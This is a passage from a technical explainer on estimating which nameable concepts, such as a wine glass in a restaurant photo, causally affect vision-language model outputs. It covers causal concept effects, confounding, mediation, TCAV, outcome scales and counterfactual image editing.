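# Estimating which human-interpretable concepts cause a vision-language model's outputs

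## Vision-language models, concepts and the causal question

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that processes images together with text and outputs scores, choices or text. People use VLMs to sort photographs, describe scenes and answer questions about pictures. Concept-level causal analysis estimates which nameable properties, such as a wine glass, a cartoon style or formal dress, change the model's output when they are changed themselves. A property can also occur regularly alongside an output without influencing it, and most of the analysis goes into distinguishing these two cases.

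Suppose someone shows a VLM a photograph of a room with laid tables and asks "Is this a restaurant?" The model answers yes. A wine glass on the nearest table may have contributed to the answer, but the white tablecloths, chalkboard menu or dim light could each have been enough. If the glass decided the answer, the model relies on a shortcut and will predictably go wrong on a private dinner party or a café that serves no wine. One can also test whether a model's judgements depend on social attributes that should make no difference, such as the sex or dress of the people in a picture.

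### The two kinds of model

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, the model on which CLIP-type models are based. CLIP has two encoders, which are networks that turn an input into a list of numbers called a vector, or embedding. One encoder takes images and the other takes captions, and both produce vectors in the same space. CLIP was trained on 400 million images with their captions from the internet. Each training step used N images and their N captions, and raised the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the N matching pairs while lowering that of the N² − N mismatched pairs.

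To classify a photograph, a user writes one caption for each option, for instance "A photo of a restaurant." and "A photo of a home dining room." CLIP computes the similarity between the image vector v and each caption vector t, and converts the similarities into probabilities:

P(caption k | image) = exp(cos(v, tₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(v, tⱼ)/τ)

Here τ, the temperature, is a constant that CLIP learned in training. The similarity depends only on the image and one caption, whereas the probability also depends on the rival captions. The probability can also exaggerate small differences in similarity. Radford and colleagues capped the scaling factor 1/τ at 100, and at that cap a lead of 0.03 in similarity becomes odds of about 95 to 5. Removing a wine glass might therefore change the probability a lot but the similarity very little, so anyone estimating the glass's effect has to specify which output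 they mean. The caption's wording also affects the result. The bare label "crane" fits both a bird and a machine, and Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a {label}." alone raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by 1.3%.

A generative VLM writes its answer. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe a simple version with three parts in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*. A vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, one per patch. A small network, the projector, converts these vectors into the space where a language model represents tokens (words or pieces of words). The language model then processes the converted patches and the question as one sequence and produces the answer token by token. For the restaurant question, a researcher can compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the start of the answer.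 In the paper's main system, the encoder has about 400 million parameters, the projector 50 million and the language model 743 billion, and the team trained only the projector.

VLMs differ in how visual information reaches the language model, which matters to researchers who want to alter that information. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes Qwen2.5-VL as simply placing the patch vectors in the language model's context. Its successor, Qwen3-VL, has additional routes. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a merger compresses each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token, and further mergers add features from three levels of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model. Changing only the input tokens leaves those additional routes untouched. Some VLMs have no separate encoder. *From Pixels to Words* (2026), which favours such "native"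 models, argues that CLIP-type encoders discard texture, local geometry and fine spatial structure before the language model receives anything. If so, the encoder could lose a small object, such as a glass at the back of a room.

The language model also contributes its own knowledge. Lee and colleagues tested their system on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult questions about images, with and without the images. It scored 56.8% with them and 42.3% without, while random guessing would score 12.2%. On the art questions of the related benchmark MMMU, it scored higher without the images (63.3%) than with them (56.7%). So a "yes" to the restaurant question may depend little on the photograph. Withholding the whole image tests whether it has a causal effect on the answer, but can't separate the effect of the glass from that of the tablecloth.

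### What counts as a concept

A concept is a property that people can name and recognise in an input. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, uses a broad default definition that includes any notion natural language can describe, such as "ear", "fluffy" or "fluffy ear". It also quotes a narrower definition from Poeta and colleagues, which includes only features important for the model's decision. Under the narrower definition, a wine glass that the model ignores is not a concept, so calling something a concept already assumes that it influences the model. The broad definition includes the glass regardless, and its influence has to be established separately.

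Objects are the simplest case. *V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025) adds attributes of objects and relations between them, which in the photograph might be the redness of the wine and the glass's position on the table. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Deng, Ju and colleagues, 2026) studies entities such as "cat" along with concepts that are harder to point to, namely visual styles ("cartoon", "Picasso"), emotions ("happiness", "disgust") and abstract concepts ("justice", "danger"). An entity usually has a clear boundary, while a style affects the whole image. Danger has no shape of its own, so a viewer has to infer it from other things in the scene, and adding or removing it means changing some of those things.

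The same pixels can show several concepts, so a concept is not the same as a region of pixels. The pixels of a glass, for example, show a drinking vessel, something transparent and perhaps a sign of expense. A saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influence an output, can highlight the glass without showing which of these properties influenced the output. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) recounts an experiment in which 50 people tried to work out whether an image classifier relied on the object in a picture or on the caption printed below it. With saliency maps, 52% got it right, about as many as would by guessing. With scores for the named concepts, they were almost always right. The experiment is good evidence that people understand explanations in terms of concepts, but not that the scores are reliable in general, because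 the two classifiers were built to differ as cleanly as possible.

A concept also differs from an internal feature of the model. While a network processes an input, its layers compute intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers have tried to match concepts to single neurons, to directions in the space of activations and to clusters of activations. Each match is a hypothesis about how the model represents the concept, and it can be wrong. For example, a direction that separates photographs with wine glasses from photographs without them may actually represent the difference between dinners and offices.

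### Present, readable and used

A researcher can tell whether a photograph contains a glass by looking at it. To test whether a model's activations reveal the glass, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the activations whether the input contained a glass. Neither method shows whether the glass affects the model's answer, which only an experiment that changes the image or the activations can establish.

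*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that information can be readable inside a model even when the model does not use it in its answer. The study used 197 pairs of images, each with an ordinary image and an edited version in which a familiar number had changed, such as an ostrich with a third leg. Asked the same counting question about both, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary images and only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 pairs, it kept its original answer after the edit. When the model wrongly gave the familiar number, reliable probes at some intermediate layer still assigned the true number a probability above one half in 49.8% of cases, and in 62.5% for the larger 7B model.

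In the 3B model, Zhou and colleagues then swapped activations between the two images of a pair at the last token of the prompt. Swaps in the middle layers had little effect. At layer 27, the shift in the model's preference between the two numbers more than tripled, from 0.067 to 0.223 on the scale of the model's raw scores. Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, instead swapped the activations of the image tokens, using Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models and simple drawn scenes. These swaps moved scores towards the other image's answer most consistently in early and middle layers. In late layers, probes could still read some of the properties, but swapping no longer gave a consistent advantage over a control. The most likely explanation for the different results is that visual information starts out in the image tokens and has to reach the end of the prompt before it can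 affect the answer, though the models and tasks differ too. In both studies, a probe succeeded at places where changing the activations had little effect.

*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) reports that probes could recover every tested aspect of a diagram from the vision encoder, although some of that information did not reach the language model's final layer. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) finds that the influence of spatial information on the answer depends on the layer, the token position and the type of prompt. A wine glass that affects the answer to "Is this a restaurant?" might therefore have no effect when the question about the same photograph is worded differently, even if a probe detects the glass equally well. A linear probe can also fail when the information is present, because the activations may encode it nonlinearly.

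### Intervention, counterfactual pairs and confounding

An intervention, written do(C = c), sets a concept C to a chosen value c and leaves unchanged whatever does not depend on C. For the restaurant, do(glass = absent) removes the glass, its shadow and its reflection in the tabletop, and keeps the tablecloths, the menu and the light as they were. The original and edited photographs form a counterfactual pair, two inputs intended to differ only in one concept and its consequences. We then ask the model the same question about both and compare the outputs. The average difference over many images is the causal concept effect (CaCE), which Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) defined for image classifiers in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*.

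Goyal and colleagues give the example of checking for bias in a classifier that labels people as doctors. To learn whether being male affects the label, one would ideally replace the men in the pictures with women in the same clothes and positions, and see whether the output changes. They call this difficult, and for some concepts it is doubtful whether one can change the concept and nothing else.

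In a comparison of unedited photographs, a model may say "restaurant" more often for those with wine glasses than for those without. The glasses may not be the cause, because photographs with wine glasses also tend to contain tablecloths and waiters. This problem is called confounding. Goyal and colleagues illustrate it with a dataset in which cars and bicycles occur together, with a correlation of 0.8, and a classifier that recognises bicycles without relying on cars. Editing the cars out of the pictures hardly changes the score for "bicycle", but many explanation methods would still name cars as a reason for the label because they pick up the correlation in the data.

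Editing protects against this only to the extent that the edit changes nothing but the intended concept. If software removes the glass and also the cutlery, it has changed two concepts, and the comparison no longer isolates the effect of either. Older experiments on VLMs often added noise to the entire image or masked random parts of it, which changes many concepts at once. Wang and colleagues instead edited only the region the question was about, then inspected the results by eye and discarded about 10% of them because the edit had failed or had changed something else as well.

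### Where researchers can intervene

The input is the easiest place to intervene. A researcher edits the photograph or the question, sends it to the model and reads the reply. This works even on closed models, which companies offer as a service without releasing the weights (the numbers set by training). *Beyond Attribution* (2024) called the perturbation of high-level concepts largely unexplored, despite its importance for explanations that apply to any model. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) starts from edited images that shift a VLM's decisions, has a VLM describe what changed, and groups the descriptions into themes. It then tests whether each theme has a causal effect by applying it to images as a new edit and checking whether the decisions shift.

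Changing activations requires access to the model's weights, because the researcher has to interrupt the computation at some layer, alter the activations and let the model continue. In a technique called steering, Deng and colleagues average the difference in activations between 100 pairs of images with and without a concept, then add the resulting vector while the model runs. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands, and sets selected features to zero to see what disappears from the output. The final embeddings of a CLIP-type model are easier to change, since anyone with the image and caption vectors can alter one and recompute the similarity. All these experiments measure the effect of a vector or a feature. If adding a "wine glass" vector changes the answer from no to yes, the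 vector can change the answer, but showing that actual glasses in photographs affect the answer through that vector requires a further experiment.

A model can also be built to allow interventions. A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts first and computes its output from them, so a researcher can set "wine glass" to absent and read off the new answer. *CFM* (2026) extends the idea to CLIP-type models and the tasks that use them. This approach requires control over how the model is built or trained, and Yeh and colleagues note that models with such interpretable parts cannot be used to explain an arbitrary existing model. In their review, Lee and colleagues also warn about leakage, in which the units for the named concepts may come to carry other information that improves accuracy. Setting "wine glass" to absent would then remove that information too.

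## Defining and computing the effect of a concept

The definition of the causal concept effect (CaCE) starts from how photographs come about. Objects, backgrounds, lighting and camera settings determine the pixels, and the pixels determine the model's output, so a concept can affect the output only through the image. Goyal and colleagues write this as a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each variable from its causes:

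(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ) = h(ε_C)

I = g(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ, ε_I)

Y = f(I)

Each concept C is 1 when present and 0 when absent. The function h determines which concepts occur together, g turns the concepts into an image I, and f is the model, which outputs Y. The terms ε_C and ε_I represent chance and anything the equations leave out. A VLM's output also depends on the question, which researchers keep fixed while they change the image.

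Anyone who can run the model can compute f exactly. Nobody knows the full g for real photographs, because it covers everything from how waiters lay tables to how a camera processes light. To intervene on C₀, one overrides the value that h supplied, leaves the other concepts alone, and computes the image and the output again. CaCE is the difference between the two average outputs:

CaCE(C₀, f) = E[f(I) | do(C₀ = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C₀ = 0)]

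For a concept with more than two values, such as the colour of a wine, one compares two chosen values. The definition assumes that one concept can change while all the others stay the same. Goyal and colleagues note that this assumption can fail when concepts exclude each other. For example, an image cannot be changed to show "outdoors" while still showing "indoors".

The average also depends on which images g produces, so a CaCE describes a model together with a collection of images. Suppose a glass raises the probability of "yes" by 0.02 in restaurants and by 0.18 elsewhere. Its CaCE is 0.10 if half of the images show restaurants, but about 0.05 if 80% do.

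### The effect in a single image

Sometimes the question is why the model gave a particular answer to a particular photograph. Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, define an individual causal concept effect for this purpose. Take an input x that arose from a situation u, and change the concept to c′:

ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′, U = u)] − f(x)

The expectation is needed because one changed situation can produce several inputs. If the glass had not been on the table, the photograph might show bare tablecloth in its place, or a little more of the plate behind it. In practice, researchers usually have one edited version x′ and compute f(x′) − f(x). Averaging these differences across inputs gives an estimate of CaCE. For text, Abraham and colleagues had people rewrite 2,299 real restaurant reviews as if the food, service, noise or ambiance had been different, which gave 15,089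 texts in all.

A concept can influence a model's output even if its average effect is zero. Yeh and colleagues describe a model whose inputs are independent fair coin flips and whose output is 1 if an odd number of them are heads. Turning over any one coin always changes the output, but it changes from 0 to 1 as often as from 1 to 0, so every coin has a CaCE of zero. The effects of a wine glass could cancel out in the same way if it made "yes" more likely on a laid table and less likely on a picnic blanket.

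### The restaurant example in numbers

In an invented example, a model answers "Is this a restaurant?" for each of 200 photographs, 100 of restaurants and 100 of other places.

| Setting | Wine glass | Photographs | Average P(yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | present | 80 | 0.95 |
| Restaurant | absent | 20 | 0.85 |
| Elsewhere | present | 20 | 0.25 |
| Elsewhere | absent | 80 | 0.15 |

The simplest comparison uses the photographs as they are. Goyal and colleagues call it ConExp, for conditional expectation, and it has the same form as CaCE without the interventions:

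ConExp(C, f) = E[f(I) | C = 1] − E[f(I) | C = 0]

With a glass, the average P(yes) is (80 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.25) / 100 = 0.81. Without one, it is (20 × 0.85 + 80 × 0.15) / 100 = 0.29. The observed difference is 0.52.

Suppose that, within each setting, the photographs with and without a glass are alike in everything else that affects the answer. Putting a glass into all 200 photographs would give an average P(yes) of (0.95 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.60, and removing every glass would give (0.85 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.50, so the causal effect is 0.10. The other 0.42 comes from the setting. Restaurants make up 80% of the photographs with a glass and 20% of those without, and a restaurant setting raises P(yes) by 0.70, which gives (0.80 − 0.20) × 0.70 = 0.42.

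One can recover the 0.10 without editing a single photograph. The method, called adjustment, compares photographs with and without a glass separately in each setting s, and weights the differences by how common each setting is:

Σₛ P(s) × (E[f | C = 1, s] − E[f | C = 0, s]) = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10

Adjustment works here because the setting is the only confounder and someone has labelled it. Suppose instead that the model ignores glasses, and that a white tablecloth raises P(yes) by 0.20. If, in both settings, 75% of the photographs with a glass and 25% of those without have a white tablecloth, then the average P(yes) in each setting is 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10 higher with a glass. The table would look the same, and adjusting for the setting would give an effect of 0.10 for a glass when the true effect is zero. Adjusting for the tablecloth as well would correct this, but the menu, the light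 and the waiter's apron might also be confounders.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that for natural images one usually cannot account for every confounder. Adjusting for the pixels, which contain all the confounders, does not solve the problem because the pixels also determine whether there is a glass. Two identical images therefore cannot differ in whether they show a glass, so there is nothing to compare. The S-Learner, one of the methods that Abraham and colleagues evaluate, fits a regression that predicts the model's output from all the labelled concepts at once, so it controls only for those concepts.

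### Total, direct and indirect effects

A cause can affect an outcome directly or through a mediator, a variable on the path between them. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) separates these routes using the outcome that would occur if the mediator took a value other than the one the cause would give it. Let x\* be the original value of the cause and x the new one, M(x) the value the mediator takes when the cause is x, and Y(x, m) the outcome when the cause is x and the mediator is m.

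| Effect | Definition |
|---|---|
| Total | E[Y(x, M(x))] − E[Y(x\*, M(x\*))] |
| Controlled direct, at m | E[Y(x, m)] − E[Y(x\*, m)] |
| Natural direct | E[Y(x, M(x\*))] − E[Y(x\*, M(x\*))] |
| Natural indirect | E[Y(x\*, M(x))] − E[Y(x\*, M(x\*))] |

Pearl's example is a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because it is measured with aspirin at its untreated level, which is none. Its controlled direct effect is not zero if aspirin is fixed at a normal dose. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the natural indirect effect is also zero, although the patient recovers when treated. So the natural direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. *Beyond Spurious Signals* (Wu, Huang and Wu, 2025) uses a "total indirect effect" for multimodal models, defined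 as the total effect minus the natural direct effect. In Pearl's example, this counts the joint effect of the drug and aspirin as indirect.

For a photograph, the mediator can be another concept. Goyal and colleagues' ideal test of a "doctor" classifier replaces men with women in the same clothes, so it measures a direct effect of sex. If the clothes also changed to those women usually wear, the comparison would include an indirect effect through clothing. Pearl points out that discrimination law concerns the direct effect, which is whether an employer would have decided the same way had only the applicant's sex or race been different. In Goyal and colleagues' equations no concept causes another, so CaCE keeps the clothes fixed.

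The mediator can also be an activation inside the model. Pearl explains that natural effects are hard to estimate in people because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. But a researcher with access to a model's weights can run it on both photographs and copy activations from one run into the other. Suppose (again with invented figures) that P(yes) is 0.50 without the glass and 0.60 with it. If the photograph shows the glass but chosen activations keep their "no glass" values, P(yes) is 0.52. If the photograph shows no glass but those activations take their "glass" values, it is 0.55. The total effect is then 0.10, the natural direct effect 0.02 and the natural indirect effect 0.05. The remaining 0.03 appears only when both the photograph and the chosen activations change. On Wu and colleagues' definition, the indirect effect is 0.08.

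*Images Speak Louder than Words* (2024) applies the method to gender bias in the VLM GLIP. The interventions replace "man" or "woman" in the text with "person", or mask the pixels that show a person. The direct effect comes from changing the input while holding the chosen model components in their original state, and the indirect effect comes from changing the components while holding the input fixed. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026), the mediator is an enlarged crop of the picture, which the models can request before answering. The indirect effect measures how much the crop's content changes the answer.

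### Concept activation vectors and TCAV

Before CaCE, the best-known way to score a named concept was Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017). The user collects pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures. Around 30 examples of the concept were enough in some of the paper's experiments. The user then runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) v is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the examples of the concept.

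The next step is to find out whether moving an image's activations slightly in this direction would raise the score of a class, say "zebra". If a(x) is the image's activation at the chosen layer and h_k the function that computes the class's score from it, the sensitivity is the directional derivative:

S(x) = ∇h_k(a(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the share of images in the class with S(x) above zero. A score of 0.9 for stripes means the "zebra" score would rise for 90% of zebra images.

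Even a random set of pictures produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ from 0.5, the value expected if the direction had nothing to do with the class. "No influence" is therefore 0.5 in TCAV and 0 in CaCE. The two scores also have different units. TCAV counts signs and ignores sizes, so a concept that would raise the score of every image by a tiny amount gets 1.00.

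A CAV also represents whatever the chosen examples have in common. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes. This helps reveal associations in the data, but it also means the vector represents more than its name suggests. A user can train the vector to separate two related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, rather than one concept from random pictures. Yeh and colleagues note that such relative scores show which concept matters more to the model, but not whether either matters at all.

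### The experiments behind CaCE

Goyal and colleagues tested these measures on images for which they could compute the true effect. In the simplest dataset, each image contained one bar. A small network classified the bar as horizontal or vertical, and the concept was the bar's colour, red or green. They varied how strongly colour correlated with orientation, then switched the colour of each test bar and measured how much the network's output changed. The average change is the true CaCE.

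For a more realistic dataset, they took an object from one photograph and pasted it into pictures of bathrooms and showers, always at the same size and place. They chose these two classes because a classifier easily confuses them. With classes that were easier to tell apart, the classifier did not use the object, so the true effect was zero.

| Images | Share with the concept in each class | True CaCE | Decoder only | Encoder–decoder | ConExp | TCAV |
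|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Bathroom / shower | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Bathroom / shower | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Bathroom / shower | 95% / 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
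| Bathroom / shower | 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |

ConExp reflected the make-up of the data at both colour splits, 60/40 and 99/1. With bars coloured 60/40, the network ignored colour, but ConExp was 0.21. If both classes are equally large, 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green bars are horizontal, so a perfect classifier that ignores colour has a ConExp of 0.20. At 99/1, the same calculation gives 0.98. The measured ConExp was 1.00, although the true effect was 0.58.

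Within each dataset, ConExp ranked the conditions correctly, because a stronger correlation in the training data raised both ConExp and the networks' reliance on the concept. Across datasets, the ranking can be wrong. ConExp is higher for the bars at 98/2 (0.97) than for the pasted object at 99/1 (0.84), but the true effect is lower (0.47 versus 0.69). TCAV's scores are between 0.94 and 1.00 in six of the eight rows, where the true effects range from 0.33 to 0.69.

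The two middle columns are Goyal and colleagues' own estimates, for use when nobody can intervene on the images directly. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network with an encoder that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder that turns a code back into an image. Their decoder also takes the concept as an input. In the decoder-only version, they draw a random code, generate one image with the concept and one without, and compare the classifier's outputs. In the encoder–decoder version, they encode a real photograph, switch the concept, decode, and compare the classifier's outputs for the new image and the original.

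The decoder-only estimates came within about 0.06 of the truth in every row. The encoder–decoder estimates were often half the true effect or less, and at 99/50 the estimate for the bars was 0.04 instead of 0.39. Perhaps the code kept some information about the colour, so switching the concept did not fully change the picture. This matters in practice because only the encoder–decoder version can explain the output for a particular photograph. That version did better on celebrity portraits, where the concept was blonde hair. In the most biased setting it gave 0.51, against a reference of 0.52. However, the reference came from another image generator, so the agreement is weaker evidence than the results for bars and bathrooms. Current image editors have largely replaced the autoencoder in this role.

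Goyal and colleagues recommend two diagnostic tests for when the true effect is unknown. The first treats the class label itself as the concept, so the effect has to be large. The second uses a dummy concept assigned at random, whose effect should be zero. They ran both on coloured handwritten digits, measuring the absolute change in probability averaged over ten classes. The absolute changes can sum to at most 2, so the maximum average is 0.2. The label's effect was 0.152 and the dummy's was 0.003. Goyal and colleagues stress that failing the tests suggests an estimate is substantially wrong, but passing them does not show that it is right. For example, a generator that always removed the cutlery along with the wine glass could pass both.

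### Choosing an outcome for a VLM

A classifier's obvious output is the score of a class. A CLIP-type model gives a similarity and a probability for each caption. A generative VLM produces text, which a researcher has to convert to a number before averaging.

For yes/no questions, a common choice is the log-odds of the first word of the answer. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Anchoring Boundary*, compute

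M = log p(Yes) − log p(No)

for a claim about an image, and again after replacing the visual information inside the model with an average. The change in M measures how much the visual information contributed. That change can rank claims differently from M itself. In their illustration, a model looking at a yellow bus prefers "the bus is red" to "the bus is yellow" by 0.10. With the visual information averaged out, it prefers "red" by 0.25. The image therefore moved the model towards "yellow" by 0.15, even though "red" still has the higher score.

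The log-odds are meaningful only if the model is likely to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No". With p(Yes) = 0.002 and p(No) = 0.001, M is 0.69, which seems to favour "yes", but the model will almost certainly begin with some other word. In *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models*, Frontera Del Valle (2026) refuses to score a model this way if the permitted answers never receive more than half of the probability. He reports five cases where his own scoring made a capable model look incapable.

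His experiments also show that the wording of the answer options is part of the outcome being measured. When asked which of nine grid cells contained an object, Qwen3-VL-4B was right for 68.5% of 200 photographs with options in English, but for only 20.0% when the same cells were given as pixel coordinates. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did about as well in English (68.0%), but it scored 39 points higher than Qwen3-VL-4B with pixel coordinates and 54 points lower with coordinates on a scale from 0 to 999. An estimate of a concept's effect on such answers could therefore be small because the model cannot use the answer format. Zhou, Zhang and Wang guarded against a related problem by wording their counting question about the edited animals in two ways. Qwen2.5-VL-3B still kept its original answer in 120 of 132 cases with the second wording, so the failure did not depend on the phrasing.

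When a model has to choose between images, the outcome can be the probability that it picks one of them. *Visual Persuasion* treats each choice as the result of a hidden score, or utility, U:

P(a chosen over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(a) − U(b))))

Under this model, the log-odds of the choice equal the difference in utility. How much an edit changes the choice probability therefore depends on the other image. An edit that adds 1 to an image's utility raises its chance of being chosen from 0.50 to 0.73 against an image of equal utility, but only from 0.95 to 0.98 against one that is 3 points lower. The vision-language model may also favour whichever image comes first, so the study shows each pair in both orders and can discard a judgement that changes with the order.

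Free text is harder to score. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) compares the log-probability of a whole answer given the real image with its log-probability given an uninformative one. The difference is summed over all the answer's tokens, most of which may have little to do with the image. A simpler outcome is whether the text mentions a concept. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) counts such mentions in models' explanations, separately for the original and the edited image. However, a model can mention a wine glass that did not affect its answer and leave out one that did, so an effect on mentions is not the same as an effect on the answer. Mentions can also be miscounted. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a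 matching method that ran words together, turned "a calm man" into "acalman", and found "man" in the wrong place.

### Scale, sampling noise and rankings

Pearl mentions that one can express an effect as a ratio as well as a difference. For VLMs, log-odds are another option. The three scales give three different answers about where the glass has a larger effect in the invented restaurant figures.

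| Effect of the glass on P(yes) | Restaurants (0.85 to 0.95) | Elsewhere (0.15 to 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Ratio | 1.12 | 1.67 |
| Change in log-odds | 1.21 | 0.64 |

The ranking of two concepts can also depend on whether their effects are measured in probability or log-odds. For example, a model might give a P(yes) of 0.50 for one photograph and 0.90 for another. Adding a chalkboard menu raises only the first, to 0.65, and adding a glass raises only the second, to 0.98. The menu has the larger average effect on probability (0.075 versus 0.04), but the glass has the larger average effect on log-odds (0.85 versus 0.31).

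Researchers who alter activations in language models have also found that the size of an effect depends on whether it is measured in probabilities or logits (raw scores before conversion to probabilities). According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), adding 2 to an answer's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. In an extreme case from *Forbidden Facts* (2023), raising a probability from 99% to 99.9999% adds less than one percentage point but requires a logit increase of 9.22. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) measured how prominent one prompt position was in the recall of a fact. The same interventions gave a ratio of 4.33 with probabilities and 1.22 with logit differences.

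The right scale depends on the purpose. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) argues that probabilities are easier to compare between models, but that logits reveal parts of a model that push an answer down, which are hard to see in probabilities once the answer's probability is near zero. The change in probability is the relevant quantity when the concern is how often a model will answer wrongly. Log-odds have an advantage for finding out what the model responds to, because they do not flatten out when the model is already confident. A ranking that holds on both scales is safer than one that holds on only one.

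Chance can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the true effects of the glass and the menu are 0.10 and 0.08, and that effects vary between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.30. With 100 separate pairs of images for each concept, each estimate has a standard error of 0.03, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.042. The estimates would be in the wrong order about 32% of the time. Reducing this to 5% would take roughly 1,200 pairs per concept. Using the same photographs for both concepts can help, because part of the variation cancels.

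A closed model that returns only text adds sampling noise, because its probabilities must be estimated from repeated answers. If it answers "yes" with probability 0.60 and a researcher asks ten times, the observed share has a standard error of 0.15, which is larger than the effect of the glass. Asking more often reduces this noise but doesn't show how the effect varies across photographs. *The Evidence Anchoring Boundary* and *Counterfactual Tests* therefore both compute uncertainty by resampling whole images, together with all their questions or answers. As a control, *Counterfactual Tests* also has the editing software reproduce pictures with no change requested. The results still differed from the originals in places, such as around a blue curtain and a window. If an outcome changes as much after this control edit as after the removal of a glass, the comparison gives no evidence that the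 glass had an effect.

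## Changing a concept in the image

When someone has already named the concept, most of the difficulty in estimating its effect is in making a good edited version of each photograph. The choice of photographs also affects the result. Finding influential concepts that nobody has named requires other methods.

### Choosing photographs and writing the edit

A researcher can remove a glass only from photographs that show one and add a glass only to photographs that don't, so the average effects of the two edits can differ. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a glass raises P(yes) by 0.02 in restaurants and by 0.18 elsewhere. If 80% of the photographs with a glass show restaurants, removing the glass lowers P(yes) by about 0.05 on average. If only 20% of the photographs without a glass show restaurants, adding one raises P(yes) by about 0.15 on average. If the collection has equal numbers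 of both kinds of photograph, its CaCE is 0.10, and estimating it requires both edits.

Choosing photographs by the model's answers also distorts the comparison between original and edited photographs. Suppose the model answers "yes" to every photograph with probability 0.60, and a researcher keeps only those that received a "yes". The recorded share of "yes" answers is then 100%, but it would fall to about 60% if the researcher asked again about the same unedited photographs. The comparison therefore needs new answers for the original photographs as well as the edited ones.

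The instruction to the editing software has to specify what to keep as well as what to change. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) uses instructions with four parts: what to keep, what to change, how the result should look and what to avoid. In one example, the stethoscope around a doctor's neck becomes a pair of red headphones, while the white coat, posture and hospital stay unchanged. This edit compares a stethoscope with headphones, whereas deleting the stethoscope would compare it with a bare neck. The results could differ, because headphones may themselves make "doctor" less likely. Similarly, replacing a wine glass with a tumbler of water is a different intervention from removing it.

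### Making the edited version

| Method | How it removes a wine glass | What else it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Covers the pixels, or stops the model from using them | Hides everything else in the region and leaves a gap that ordinary photographs don't have |
| Cut-and-paste | Copies a piece of bare tablecloth over the glass | Leaves visible edges, mismatched light, and the glass's shadow |
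| Generative editing | Has an image model redraw the photograph | Alters fine detail anywhere in the picture, or removes things that often accompany a glass |
| Fully synthetic scenes | Creates both pictures from scratch | Makes both pictures unlike real photographs, and may vary other details if an image generator draws them |

With masking, the result can depend on what fills the hole. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, argue that black patches, noise and blur all make explanations unstable, and they propose a method for CLIP-type models that leaves the pixels alone. The method groups similar patch vectors from the image encoder into clusters (seven in the paper's illustrations), so that the patches showing an animal, for example, tend to end up together. It then blocks attention, the mechanism through which the encoder combines information from different patches,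 to one cluster at a time in every layer. If s is the original similarity between image and caption, and sₖ the similarity with cluster k blocked, the importance of the cluster is

wₖ = Δsₖ / Σⱼ Δsⱼ, where Δsₖ = s − sₖ

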